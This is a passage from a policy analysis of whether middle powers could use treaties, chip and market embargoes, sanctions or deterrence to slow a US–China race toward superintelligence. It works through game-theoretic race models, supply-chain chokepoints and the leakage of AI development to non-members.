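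Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He wanted governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation against the club, which they might do for a treaty that most of them supported. The United States seems very unlikely to accept such an amendment to help a coalition formed against its own AI companies. The penalty for staying outside also grows with the size of the club's market. Brazil would lose little by being excluded from a club of Finland and Kenya, so a club needs some large economies among its founders before the penalty can persuade others to join.

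### When a state would pause for its own sake

Participation games treat the danger as something that members can reduce at a fixed loss to themselves. Models of an AI race are meant to explain why states create the danger in the first place. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which a selfish state would stop racing. Two of the paper's seven authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

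In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine what they do:

- Δ, the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. Zero means that the two are level.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. Both states bear it, whoever caused it, and it can be greater than 1.
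- σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.
- s, the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The last figure means a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

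If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

These values put the two states in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so damaging that both prefer to pause whatever the other does. In Preemption, both race because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level. In Trust, each does whatever it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

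A middle power that tried to build superintelligence would be a laggard, so its two thresholds matter most here. It pauses in response to a rival's pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P / (1 − s) − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)P / (1 − s) − 1.

If the winner gets everything (W = 1), σ is 0.2 and the gap is 1, then B is 0.75 and P is 0.993. The laggard pauses alongside its rival if it thinks uncontrolled superintelligence would be at least 2.5 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It pauses alone if it thinks the ratio is at least 5.3. The table compares this case with that of two evenly matched rivals.

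| The state pauses if C is at least | Two level rivals (gap 0) | Leader (gap 1) | Laggard (gap 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| when the other pauses | 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| when the other races | 2.2 | 0 | 5.3 |

The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If σ falls to 0.1, so that a lead counts for more, the laggard's thresholds rise to 4.2 and 18.7. If W falls to 0.7, they drop to 1.4 and 3.4. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives a reason to expect a smaller winner's advantage. A state can dominate the others with AI only if it keeps control of the AI, and the rapid self-improvement that would create a big lead also makes losing control more likely.

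A middle power's choice to race or pause has very little effect on its own expected payoff, even though the laggard's thresholds look demanding. With a gap of 1, the laggard wins 0.7% of the time if both states act alike. Racing alone raises this to 1.4%, and pausing alone lowers it to 0.3%. When C is 10 and the superpower is racing, the middle power's expected payoff is −1.494 if it races too and −1.492 if it pauses. Its pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 14.95% and changes the superpower's payoff by less than 0.01. If the superpower paused as well, the middle power's payoff would rise to 0.007, more than six hundred times the improvement it could achieve alone.

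A middle power therefore gives up and gains almost nothing by promising not to build superintelligence. The drawbacks that matter are those in the participation game, where members lose access to foreign AI and suffer retaliation. The benefit of joining has to come from changing what a superpower does.

The model has only two players, so it cannot show whether that would happen. When the gap between them is 1, the leader pauses however bad a catastrophe would be, because it expects to beat the laggard anyway. This result would apply if the United States were racing against Brazil, but it is racing against China, which is much closer, and a pause by Brazil would not change that race. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would make a stable moratorium less likely.

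In the model, a state that "pauses" can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. Mutual restraint is therefore a slower race with a guaranteed safe finish, which is much more attractive than an indefinite ban. The states also choose only once, so neither can change its mind as superintelligence gets closer. The paper acknowledges that a state might rationally pause at first and then race once further safety work brought smaller gains than beating its rival.

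They argue that governments have come to see loss of control as more harmful, which would bring a moratorium nearer. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including the first AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Within the model, a moratorium can indeed be rational above some value of C. But the claim that the superpowers are moving towards that value needs newer evidence, and the recent evidence from Washington suggests the opposite.

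### Other models of the race

Roussel and colleagues built on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and decides how much speed to sacrifice for safety. The danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. A catastrophe in this model is exactly as bad as losing to a completely hated rival, so a team that feels any less enmity would rather lose than see a disaster. Roussel and colleagues also allow for catastrophes far worse than any defeat.

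Some middle powers have a better reason to restrain themselves because they could otherwise add another team to the race. If Britain or the United Arab Emirates could become a serious contender, its withdrawal from the race would leave the others with one fewer rival to fear.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This is awkward for treaties that rely on openness. The Paris declaration, for example, includes a promise to publish test results, which reveal ability by design. A treaty could try to share evidence of compliance while keeping ability secret, since an inspector can confirm, without disclosing how good a state's models are, that the state has not started a forbidden training run.

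Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, concentrate on the United States and China. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, examined a race to AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to build it receives A and the second receives B. If either country hurries, both pay a cost *c*. A careful country whose rival hurries has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

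(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 1.6. When *c* is 1, each country hurries whatever the other does. When *c* is 2, each will hold back if it trusts the other to do so, a situation close to the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman described.

In a second version, the race lasts many rounds, and in each round there is a chance *p* that nobody succeeds. The countries can then sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that being careful brings better returns along the way. In the example with *c* = 1, the advantage per round has to be greater than

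0.6 × (1 − p) / p.

If success is unlikely in any given round, an advantage of 0.07 is enough when *p* is 0.9, but it has to exceed 1.8 when *p* is 0.25. This is another reason to seek a treaty early, while governments think the decisive breakthrough is some way off.

Abraham and colleagues disagree with Roussel and colleagues about whether a state would ever pause alone. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, both countries incur *c* as soon as one of them hurries, so a country whose rival is already racing has nothing left to protect and might as well race too. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's carelessness matters, so a careful state can still save everyone by winning. Neither assumption is very encouraging for a middle power, which is very unlikely to win.

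A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduces the question to one ratio. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too when the risk of doom exceeds

1 / (1 + k).

For a state that considers doom nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. This assumes that a state racing alone is certain to win, which makes racing more tempting than it is in Roussel and colleagues' model. The other RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a game in which the two superpowers sabotage each other. Adding new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike makes the outcome worse, and conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes dangers shared by both sides.

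In all these models, superpowers can have selfish reasons to stop if they think the shared danger is great enough. But the models leave out other countries, so they can represent middle powers' influence only as an outside factor, such as a penalty for racing or a reward for holding back.

### Reasons the payoffs leave out

A government may worry more about its neighbours than about superintelligence. Saudi Arabia watches the United Arab Emirates, for example, and Pakistan watches India. Suppose two rivals outside the coalition of six each agree to join only if the other does. With eight members, each would pay 2.25. If each valued the other's restraint at more than that, both would join, although neither would have joined alone. A country gets this benefit only if it joins, unlike the general reduction in danger. The benefit would be smaller if the treaty allowed members to use foreign models,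 since a rival could give up its own laboratory and rent military AI from a superpower.

Whether a state joins also depends on its voters. *Stable International Agreements on Transfrontier Pollution with Ratification Constraints* (Currarini and Tulkens, 2004) models each country's participation as depending on a domestic vote, because international agreements need approval at home. A treaty that benefits a country as a whole can fail in parliament if the losses fall on a powerful industry. Voters can also push a government into a treaty that its economists would rather leave to others.

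In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI commissioned the poll, and support for a ban might shrink if the question mentioned losing the best American software. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite mostly surveyed Americans, so they are a poor guide to what voters in Indonesia or Nigeria would accept.

Reputation could favor either joining or staying out. Early members help to write the rules, and a state known for keeping difficult promises may find partners more easily in other negotiations. A government that has praised a treaty in public will find it embarrassing to leave. But a country that depends on American protection may care more about its reputation for loyalty in Washington. Such concerns can change a decision when the gain is 0.33, but they are unlikely to outweigh a loss of 11.

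Governments also disagree about the danger. In the example with ten states, a government that puts the risk at 15% gains 3 from a working coalition, while one that puts it at 5% gains only 1, much less than its share of the retaliation. The founders would therefore have to be the more worried governments, and they would face retaliation for a coalition that also protects the sceptics. Persuading a sceptic that the danger is real would help to find a sixth member but would not bring in a seventh.

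Officials in Ottawa and Washington could accept the same estimate of the risk of losing control of superintelligence and reasonably reach opposite conclusions about what to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a risk above 10% if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A middle power has no prospect of winning that could make such a risk worth taking.

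## Whether the coalition could change what the superpowers do

The benefit of joining therefore depends on whether the coalition's supplies, markets and threats could make Washington or Beijing slow down.

A supplier's power over a customer depends partly on its market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching, the customer's stockpiles, and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. The table applies these factors to the American AI industry, which depends more on middle powers than China's does. The times are rough estimates.

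| Lever | Main holders | When American AI companies would feel it | Time to replace | Main cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Over years, or sooner if repairs also stopped | A decade or more | Sales and American components |
| Advanced chip manufacture | Taiwan, South Korea | Within months | Three to five years | Their largest industry and American protection |
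| Fast memory | South Korea | Within months | Several years | Up to a quarter of exports |
| Chipmaking chemicals and tools | Japan | Within months for chemicals | One year to many, depending on the product | Customers who may never return |
| Data-centre sites and power | Gulf states and others | At once, for the computers there | One to three years | Idle data centres |
| Customers | EU, Britain, Japan, India and others | At once | Investors could cover the loss for a time | The best AI models |

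### Chipmaking machines and factories

One of ASML's standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines costs €170 million to €200 million, and one of the newest type costs about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. An embargo on these machines would mainly delay new factories, because machines already installed would keep running. The Dutch could also disrupt existing factories by stopping repairs and the supply of spare parts.

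ASML has little spare capacity to supply a customer that wants to stockpile its machines. It planned to raise output by 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028, but demand was running ahead of those plans, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

A ban on direct sales to the United States would cost the Netherlands fairly little. ASML sold €4.1 billion there in 2025, an eighth of its €32.7 billion total, and ASML (2026) expects total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion this year. But the ban would miss most of the factories that make American AI chips, because they are in Taiwan. To reach those factories, the Dutch would need Taiwan's help or would have to threaten Taiwan as well, and €28.1 billion of ASML's 2025 sales went to Asia. The United States could also retaliate by restricting the supply of light sources for ASML's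 EUV machines, which ASML makes in San Diego.

A Taiwanese embargo would work much faster. TSMC makes almost all AI processors, in only a couple of plants, according to MIRI. A chip takes several months to make and package, so deliveries would stop within a year.

However, TSMC is moving some of this capacity to Arizona. It announced its first factory there in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company finished the second building in 2025 and expects it to produce 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027. The article also reports that a third should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade, and that work on a fifth began on 4 December 2026. Much of the wait comes after construction, because engineers can need up to a year to get a production line working reliably once the machines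 are installed (TrendForce, 2025).

When TSMC planned to invest $165 billion in the United States, it expected Arizona to hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. The planned investment has since grown to $265 billion. Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, is further behind. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026.

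*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers would build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". That looks about right for American chip manufacture, and several of those years have already passed. Intel makes advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung is building a factory in Texas. In an emergency, the US government could take control of foreign-owned plants, though it would still need Dutch parts, Japanese chemicals and engineers who knew the equipment.

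Taiwan is also the state least able to use its own leverage. It relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so an embargo on the United States would put the island at risk. Taiwan will therefore probably never join the coalition, which would leave the coalition without the leverage of Taiwan's factories.

### Memory and chemicals

In 2025, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI processors. The other large maker, Micron, is American but produces much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan. If South Korea stopped sales, American companies would run short once their stocks ran out, and Micron would need years to fill the gap. Micron would also need more EUV machines from the Netherlands, so the shortage would last longer if the Dutch joined the embargo. South Korea would risk its alliance with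 the United States and about a quarter of its goods exports.

Japan tried a restriction of this kind in 2019, when it tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals it sold to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and South Korea developed domestic suppliers to reduce its dependence on Japan (Bennett School, 2026). Some Japanese companies permanently lost business.

Withholding chemicals would work quickly, since some spoil within months and customers cannot store years of supply. But the Korean case suggests that using a chokepoint gives customers a reason to pay for a replacement, even an expensive one, and a threat may do the same. The coalition could probably use most of these levers effectively only once. New ones take a long time to create. Winter-Levy and his colleagues trace Taiwan's position to investments in the early 1980s.

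### Electricity and customers

A country that hosts data centres can cut off their power in a day. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda argued in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) that the location of new electricity supply will affect where companies develop AI and who owns it. This gives energy-rich middle powers some influence, particularly because American grids struggle to connect new data centres quickly.

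But a host controls only the computers on its own soil, and it needs American companies to equip and use its data centres. Chatham House points out that even the United Arab Emirates depends on Nvidia and OpenAI for its part of the Stargate project. If the Emirates turned off the power, the companies would lose that site and the Emirates would get no more chips. Most of American companies' large data centres are in the United States, so hosts still have little leverage, although they would have more if developers moved more of their work abroad.

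Closing markets would be simpler, since every member has customers. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each earn about half of their revenue outside the United States, though this covers everything they sell. Suppose an American AI company also earned half of its revenue abroad, with almost none from China. The September signatories, the rest of the EU and India together have 29% of world GDP, which is about half of the GDP outside the two superpowers. If they all stopped buying, the company might lose

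0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

of its revenue. That would alarm its shareholders, but it might not stop its research. Investors already fund AI companies in the hope of much larger profits later. Serving customers also takes a great many chips, and a company short of computing power could switch the chips that had served those customers to research. For as long as the money lasted, the embargo might speed up the work it was meant to stop.

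The EU already has some of the legal power it would need. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of €3 billion, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. Losing access to the EU market would hurt it more. But the Commission can use these powers only against breaches of the AI Act, which does not forbid superintelligence and largely exempts research before release. A company could build a superintelligent system for its own use and never offer it in Europe.

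### How much time an embargo could buy

Chips already in data centres would keep working after an embargo began, though MIRI expects the stock of a country outside its proposed treaty to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage, but thinks this would take many years for a country with little computing power. The United States has more computing power than any other country, so its researchers would be much better placed to make up for a shortage this way.

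A simple calculation shows why timing matters so much. Suppose a superpower doubles its stock of chips every year, and better methods triple what it can do with each chip, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for training. Its effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. Now suppose an embargo stops all new chips, and a fifth of the old ones fail each year. Effective computing power still grows by

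3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times

a year. The pace of progress, measured in logarithms, falls to

ln 2.4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.49,

or about half. So the embargo roughly doubles the time the superpower still needs, until its own factories replace the missing supplies. If it needed *T* more years before the embargo, and replacement takes *R* years, the delay is about

- *T* years, when *T* is less than *R*/2, and
- *R*/2 years, when *T* is greater.

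If replacing the embargoed goods took four years, an embargo that began five years before superintelligence would delay it by about two years. One that began six months before would delay it by about six months. In this calculation, starting more than two years ahead adds no further delay, but it leaves more time for diplomacy.

The true delay could be longer, because researchers need computers for the experiments that produce better methods. It could also be shorter if AI systems took over much of that research, or if Arizona already supplied a good share of the chips. Either way, an embargo would delay a government that wanted to continue but would not by itself stop it.

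Amadori and colleagues accept that a government close to building superintelligence would also be more willing to bear the cost. The coalition would therefore have to act while superintelligence still seemed distant, when its own voters would be least willing to give up American AI.

### What chip controls did to China

China is a determined state that cannot buy the best chipmaking equipment, and it still appears to be years from making its own. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype of the light source for such a machine, with a claimed 90% of its components made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the prototype three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, while commercial machines need at least 250, and the light source is only one component.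 Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within the next decade.

China has done better with older deep ultraviolet machines and began producing its own immersion version, the most capable type, in 2026. But James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China is making about five a year, compared with ASML's 130. "A handful of years" therefore looks much too short for lithography.

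A state under pressure also has reason to exaggerate its progress. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China may announce prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the controls are pointless. A coalition would have to expect similar announcements and not give up too soon.

The controls slowed China's chip industry more than its AI. Chinese companies could still buy older equipment, and five foreign toolmakers sold China $38 billion of chipmaking technology in 2024, according to a US congressional committee's figures in the Taipei Times. Chinese developers also found ways to do more with fewer chips, which helped them stay within about six months of the American leaders. China's government kept its ambitions and spent heavily on replacements.

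The US export controls on China are only a partial test of the middle-power plan, because Washington never offered to lift them if China stopped developing advanced AI, and the coalition would make such an offer. The Chinese case is therefore better evidence of how much an embargo can slow a state than of whether it can persuade the state to change its policy.

### When broad sanctions have changed a policy

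The best-known count of economic sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues, covers 204 cases from the First World War to 2000. They judged about a third at least partly successful. Sanctions worked about half the time when the demand was modest, but only about 30% of the time when the demand was for a major policy change. Other scholars consider these figures too generous. Most of the targets were much weaker than the countries sanctioning them.

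MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its arsenal through years of severe sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after the United States and the EU cut its oil sales and its access to banks, but the agreement collapsed after the United States left it in 2018. Countries with more than half of world GDP sanctioned Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the war continued. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1% that year and grew by about 4% in each of the next two.

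The coalition's task would be harder. It would have 29% of world GDP and the United States has about 26%, so it would be sanctioning an economy nearly its own size.

The most encouraging precedent is China's use of rare earths, the metals in many magnets and electronic parts. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on these metals, which American industry could not quickly get elsewhere. Within three weeks Trump and Xi had agreed a truce. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its own export controls to many more Chinese companies, while China suspended the new restrictions. So an American government will give way when a shortage is close and it can end it with small concessions. The United States had also begun paying for rare-earth mines and magnet factories at home. A permanent halt to superintelligence is a far bigger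 demand, but the same pressure might win something smaller, such as inspections or notice of large training runs.

### Pressure that reaches only one superpower

A chip embargo would hurt the United States much more than China, because Chinese companies already have trouble buying the best chips and depend less on European customers for their AI. If American progress slowed to half its speed and China's pace stayed the same, China would close a six-month gap in a year. Americans who fear Chinese dominance would have good reason to say that the coalition helps China.

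A general trade embargo would instead hurt China more, because its goods exports are worth about a fifth of its GDP, against about 7% for the United States. The coalition could try to balance the pressure by withholding chip supplies from the United States and closing its markets to Chinese goods. But its members would then lose both American AI and Chinese manufactures, a heavy loss for countries that may already see little net benefit in joining.

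Pressure on only one superpower could help or harm, depending on what the other wants. In the earlier trust dilemma, each side got 3 points if both held back and 2 if it raced alone. A penalty large enough to make the United States hold back would also remove China's reason to race, since China would then get 3 for restraint and only 2 for racing. If racing alone were worth 4 to China, it would keep racing, and the United States would have held back without getting Chinese restraint in return. The American government cannot tell which payoff China faces, so it would want proof of Chinese restraint before giving in to the pressure.

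Inspections matter nearly as much as penalties. A coalition could offer the superpowers neutral inspectors and promise to penalize whichever one broke a joint halt. That would give the United States some protection against being the only one to stop, if it believed the coalition would actually punish China.

### Threats of force

The European proposal builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, a threat of sabotage introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The sabotage they describe could begin with cyberattacks and end with strikes on data centres.

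Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, broke the argument into steps and estimated the chance of each, taking the United States as leader. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if America gets superintelligence alone (70%). It must then act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Together these give

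0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

Critics doubt each step. China might expect to catch up by copying the leader, or fear that an attack would escalate into nuclear war. The United States could protect its data centres or advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Defenders reply that a threat can work without a clear red line. Delaney notes that NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do before an ally shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Early attacks could also be mild, so that the other side learned where the line was while there was still time to negotiate.

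Britain, France or India would find such a threat harder to make. China could absorb a good deal of American retaliation, whereas a middle power could not. Let *D* be the chance that superintelligence destroys a country if it does nothing, *e* the chance that an attack removes this danger, and *N* the chance that retaliation destroys the attacker. Attacking improves its odds of survival only if

(1 − N) × (1 − (1 − e)D) > 1 − D.

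If an attack has an even chance of working, a government that puts *D* at 30% should attack only if *N* is below about 18%, while one that puts *D* at 90% could accept an *N* of up to about 82%. A nuclear strike on either superpower would make *N* close to 100%, so almost no government could rationally carry it out. A superpower would know this and might ignore the threat. Sabotage would have a lower *N*, but also a lower *e*, because it would probably cause only a short delay.

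Nuclear weapons also give these countries a reason to wait. Delaney points out that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every warhead, and a few dozen surviving warheads could deter an attack. A British government that believed this would have less to fear from a superintelligence under American control, but its nuclear-armed submarines would not protect it from one that nobody controlled.

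Middle powers would have one advantage over China in making threats. If China attacked American data centres while expanding its own, Americans would assume it wanted to win the race. Coalition members that had stopped their development could more plausibly say they wanted only to prevent a disaster. But China could offer to halt a rival programme if America halted its own, and most middle powers have no such programme to give up.

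## Where AI development would go if members stopped

If the superpowers refused to slow down, the members of a treaty would still have stopped their own most ambitious AI projects, and some of that work would start again elsewhere. Economists measure this leakage with a ratio:

leakage rate = rise in restricted activity outside ÷ cut in restricted activity inside.

If members cancel training that would have used 100 units of computing power, and outsiders use 30 more units as a result, the rate is 30% and the world total falls by 70. The rate can exceed 100%, for example if a researcher gets more done after leaving a Paris laboratory with few chips for a Californian one with many.

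Nobody has measured the rate at which AI development would move to other countries if members stopped, since no group of countries has yet stopped large training runs. There are better figures for how much AI development members have that could move.

### Who has the computers and the researchers

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects who will own AI chips in 2031. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers researchers, using a sample of more than 10,000 people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025.

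| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| AI computing power in 2031, by owner (projected) | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Top AI researchers in 2025, by place of work | 34% | 41% | 25% |

The 18% overstates what middle powers control, because American companies own many of the data centres outside the United States. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies do from what happens on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, and Vietnamese companies hold one. Being a company's home country or hosting its operations is not enough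 by itself to give a government control.

Other countries' share is even smaller at the frontier. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's analysis of Epoch's data. The best-known developers elsewhere are Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto and Google DeepMind in London, which Google owns and supplies with computers. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI that year and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI.

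Middle powers therefore have a much larger share of AI researchers than of AI training. The conference sample is only a rough guide, since it includes many people who will never work on a frontier model and misses engineers whose employers don't let them publish. But it suggests that skilled people are the most valuable resource a treaty could drive away.

### How the work would leave

Researchers move less readily than one might expect. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations in 2019. In 2025, after six years of worsening relations between the two countries, 87 were still in the United States. But those researchers had good jobs to stay for, and a ban would abolish some similar jobs in member countries. Europe already struggles to keep its talent. Only 60% of the top researchers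 who took their first degrees in Europe still work there, compared with 77% for South Korea and 89% for the United States.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), and most of the fall is recent. While it lasted, this decline would limit how much AI development moved there from treaty members, but the US government could reverse it by offering visas to anyone whose project a treaty had closed.

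If members employed half of the top researchers outside the superpowers, and a fifth of those researchers left for America or China, the number of top researchers in the two superpowers would rise by about 3%. Even a small increase could matter, because a few people may know how to do something that a rival laboratory can't. Chinese companies think individual researchers matter. Tencent, for example, hired Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher, according to KrASIA.

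A company can move a project without moving its staff. Google could quickly move a training run from London to California, and Mistral could rent computers in Virginia. A treaty that restricted only activity on members' territory would not stop Mistral from training in Virginia, and one that restricted only members' own companies would not stop Google from training in Finland. Members would need both rules, and even then a company could move its head office to a country outside the treaty.

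Chips would move too. Factories can currently sell nearly every advanced chip they make, so if a French company stops buying them, an American company will probably buy them instead. For new chips, the leakage rate could be close to 100% unless the members also limited production or sales. Used chips can be resold, and the trade is hard to police. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100 chips into China (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. Some of it appears to have passed through Malaysia, a middle power. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion.

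Outsiders can also rent chips remotely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be reaching between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud services. The range is wide because providers do not share the figure. A member that closed its own laboratories but did not check how tenants used its data centres could end up hosting the work it had given up.

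Investment would probably move first. Investors who expected a ban would stop funding large training projects in member countries before the treaty took effect, and perhaps before parliaments had voted on it. The obvious destination for their money would be the United States, which funded 1,953 new AI companies in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country.

Open-weight models can bring the forbidden capability back into member countries. The Carnegie researchers describe a pattern in which a Chinese open-weight model soon follows each leading American release. If the treaty forbade only development, a company in Toronto could train such a model a little further for its own purposes and have a system it could not lawfully have built. To prevent this, the treaty's limit on training computation would have to cover the computation used to train the original model as well as the company's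 own.

### What would change in the world total

Suppose members hold 10 of the world's 100 units of frontier computing power, which is generous given their small part in frontier training. If they stop all their frontier work and half of it moves to non-members, the members' 10 units fall to zero and the non-members' 90 rise to 95. The leakage rate is 50%, and the world total falls by 5%.

World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson shows in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, growth makes up a 5% cut in

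ln(1 / 0.95) / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.043 years,

or about 16 days. The table repeats the calculation for other leakage rates. Its last two columns show how much computing power outsiders gain and how many days of ordinary growth that is worth.

| Leakage rate | Change in world total | Time to make up the cut | Outsiders' gain | Worth to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10% | 32 days | 0% | none |
| 50% | −5% | 16 days | 5.6% | 17 days |
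| 100% | 0% | none | 11.1% | 32 days |

Leakage therefore makes very little difference to the pace at the frontier. With no leakage, the treaty would delay the superpowers' progress by about a month. With full leakage, it would speed up their progress by about a month. If safety depends on the least restrained developer, the outsiders' gain matters more than the fall in total AI development worldwide.

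The gain would be larger if one company got all the computing power that left the members. A developer with 15 units that acquired five more would have a third more computing power, equal to about three months of growth. But it seems unlikely that the leader would get all of it. Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, and much of what left the members would probably also be used outside them, to run chatbots or recommend videos.

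### Why a member would still care

Almost all of the harm from leakage falls on the countries that AI development leaves. A French finance minister would hardly care about a month's difference in timing but would care about losing Mistral.

The leakage rate does not capture this harm well. Suppose a company in a member state has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 train models above the ceiling and 900 build lawful products from them. If only the 100 go abroad, the country loses a tenth of the jobs, but if investors move the whole company to be near its best researchers, the country loses them all. The leakage rate is 100% in both cases, although the second loss is ten times as large. The loss is also hard to reverse, because people who have moved their families and sold their flats may not return if the treaty fails.

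In the earlier example of ten middle powers, each member of a working coalition of six was only 0.33 better off after losing 1 in business and access to AI. If departing companies raised that loss to 1.4, it would exceed the benefit of membership and the coalition would collapse. Leakage can therefore defeat a treaty even when too little computing power moves to affect the danger.

The losses would also be uneven. Britain, France and Canada do most of the frontier work outside the superpowers, and the companies affected would lobby their governments. Some countries are already losing AI talent without a treaty. India had the largest net outflow in 2025 among the countries ThePrint compared, more than twice Canada's, and its government might be reluctant to give those who remain another reason to leave.

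### The comparison with carbon

Climate policy has the same problem, and researchers have studied it there for much longer. If a country taxes carbon, its steelworks may lose orders to foreign steelworks that don't pay the tax. In addition, when some countries burn less coal and oil, fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. Most studies find that this second effect is larger.

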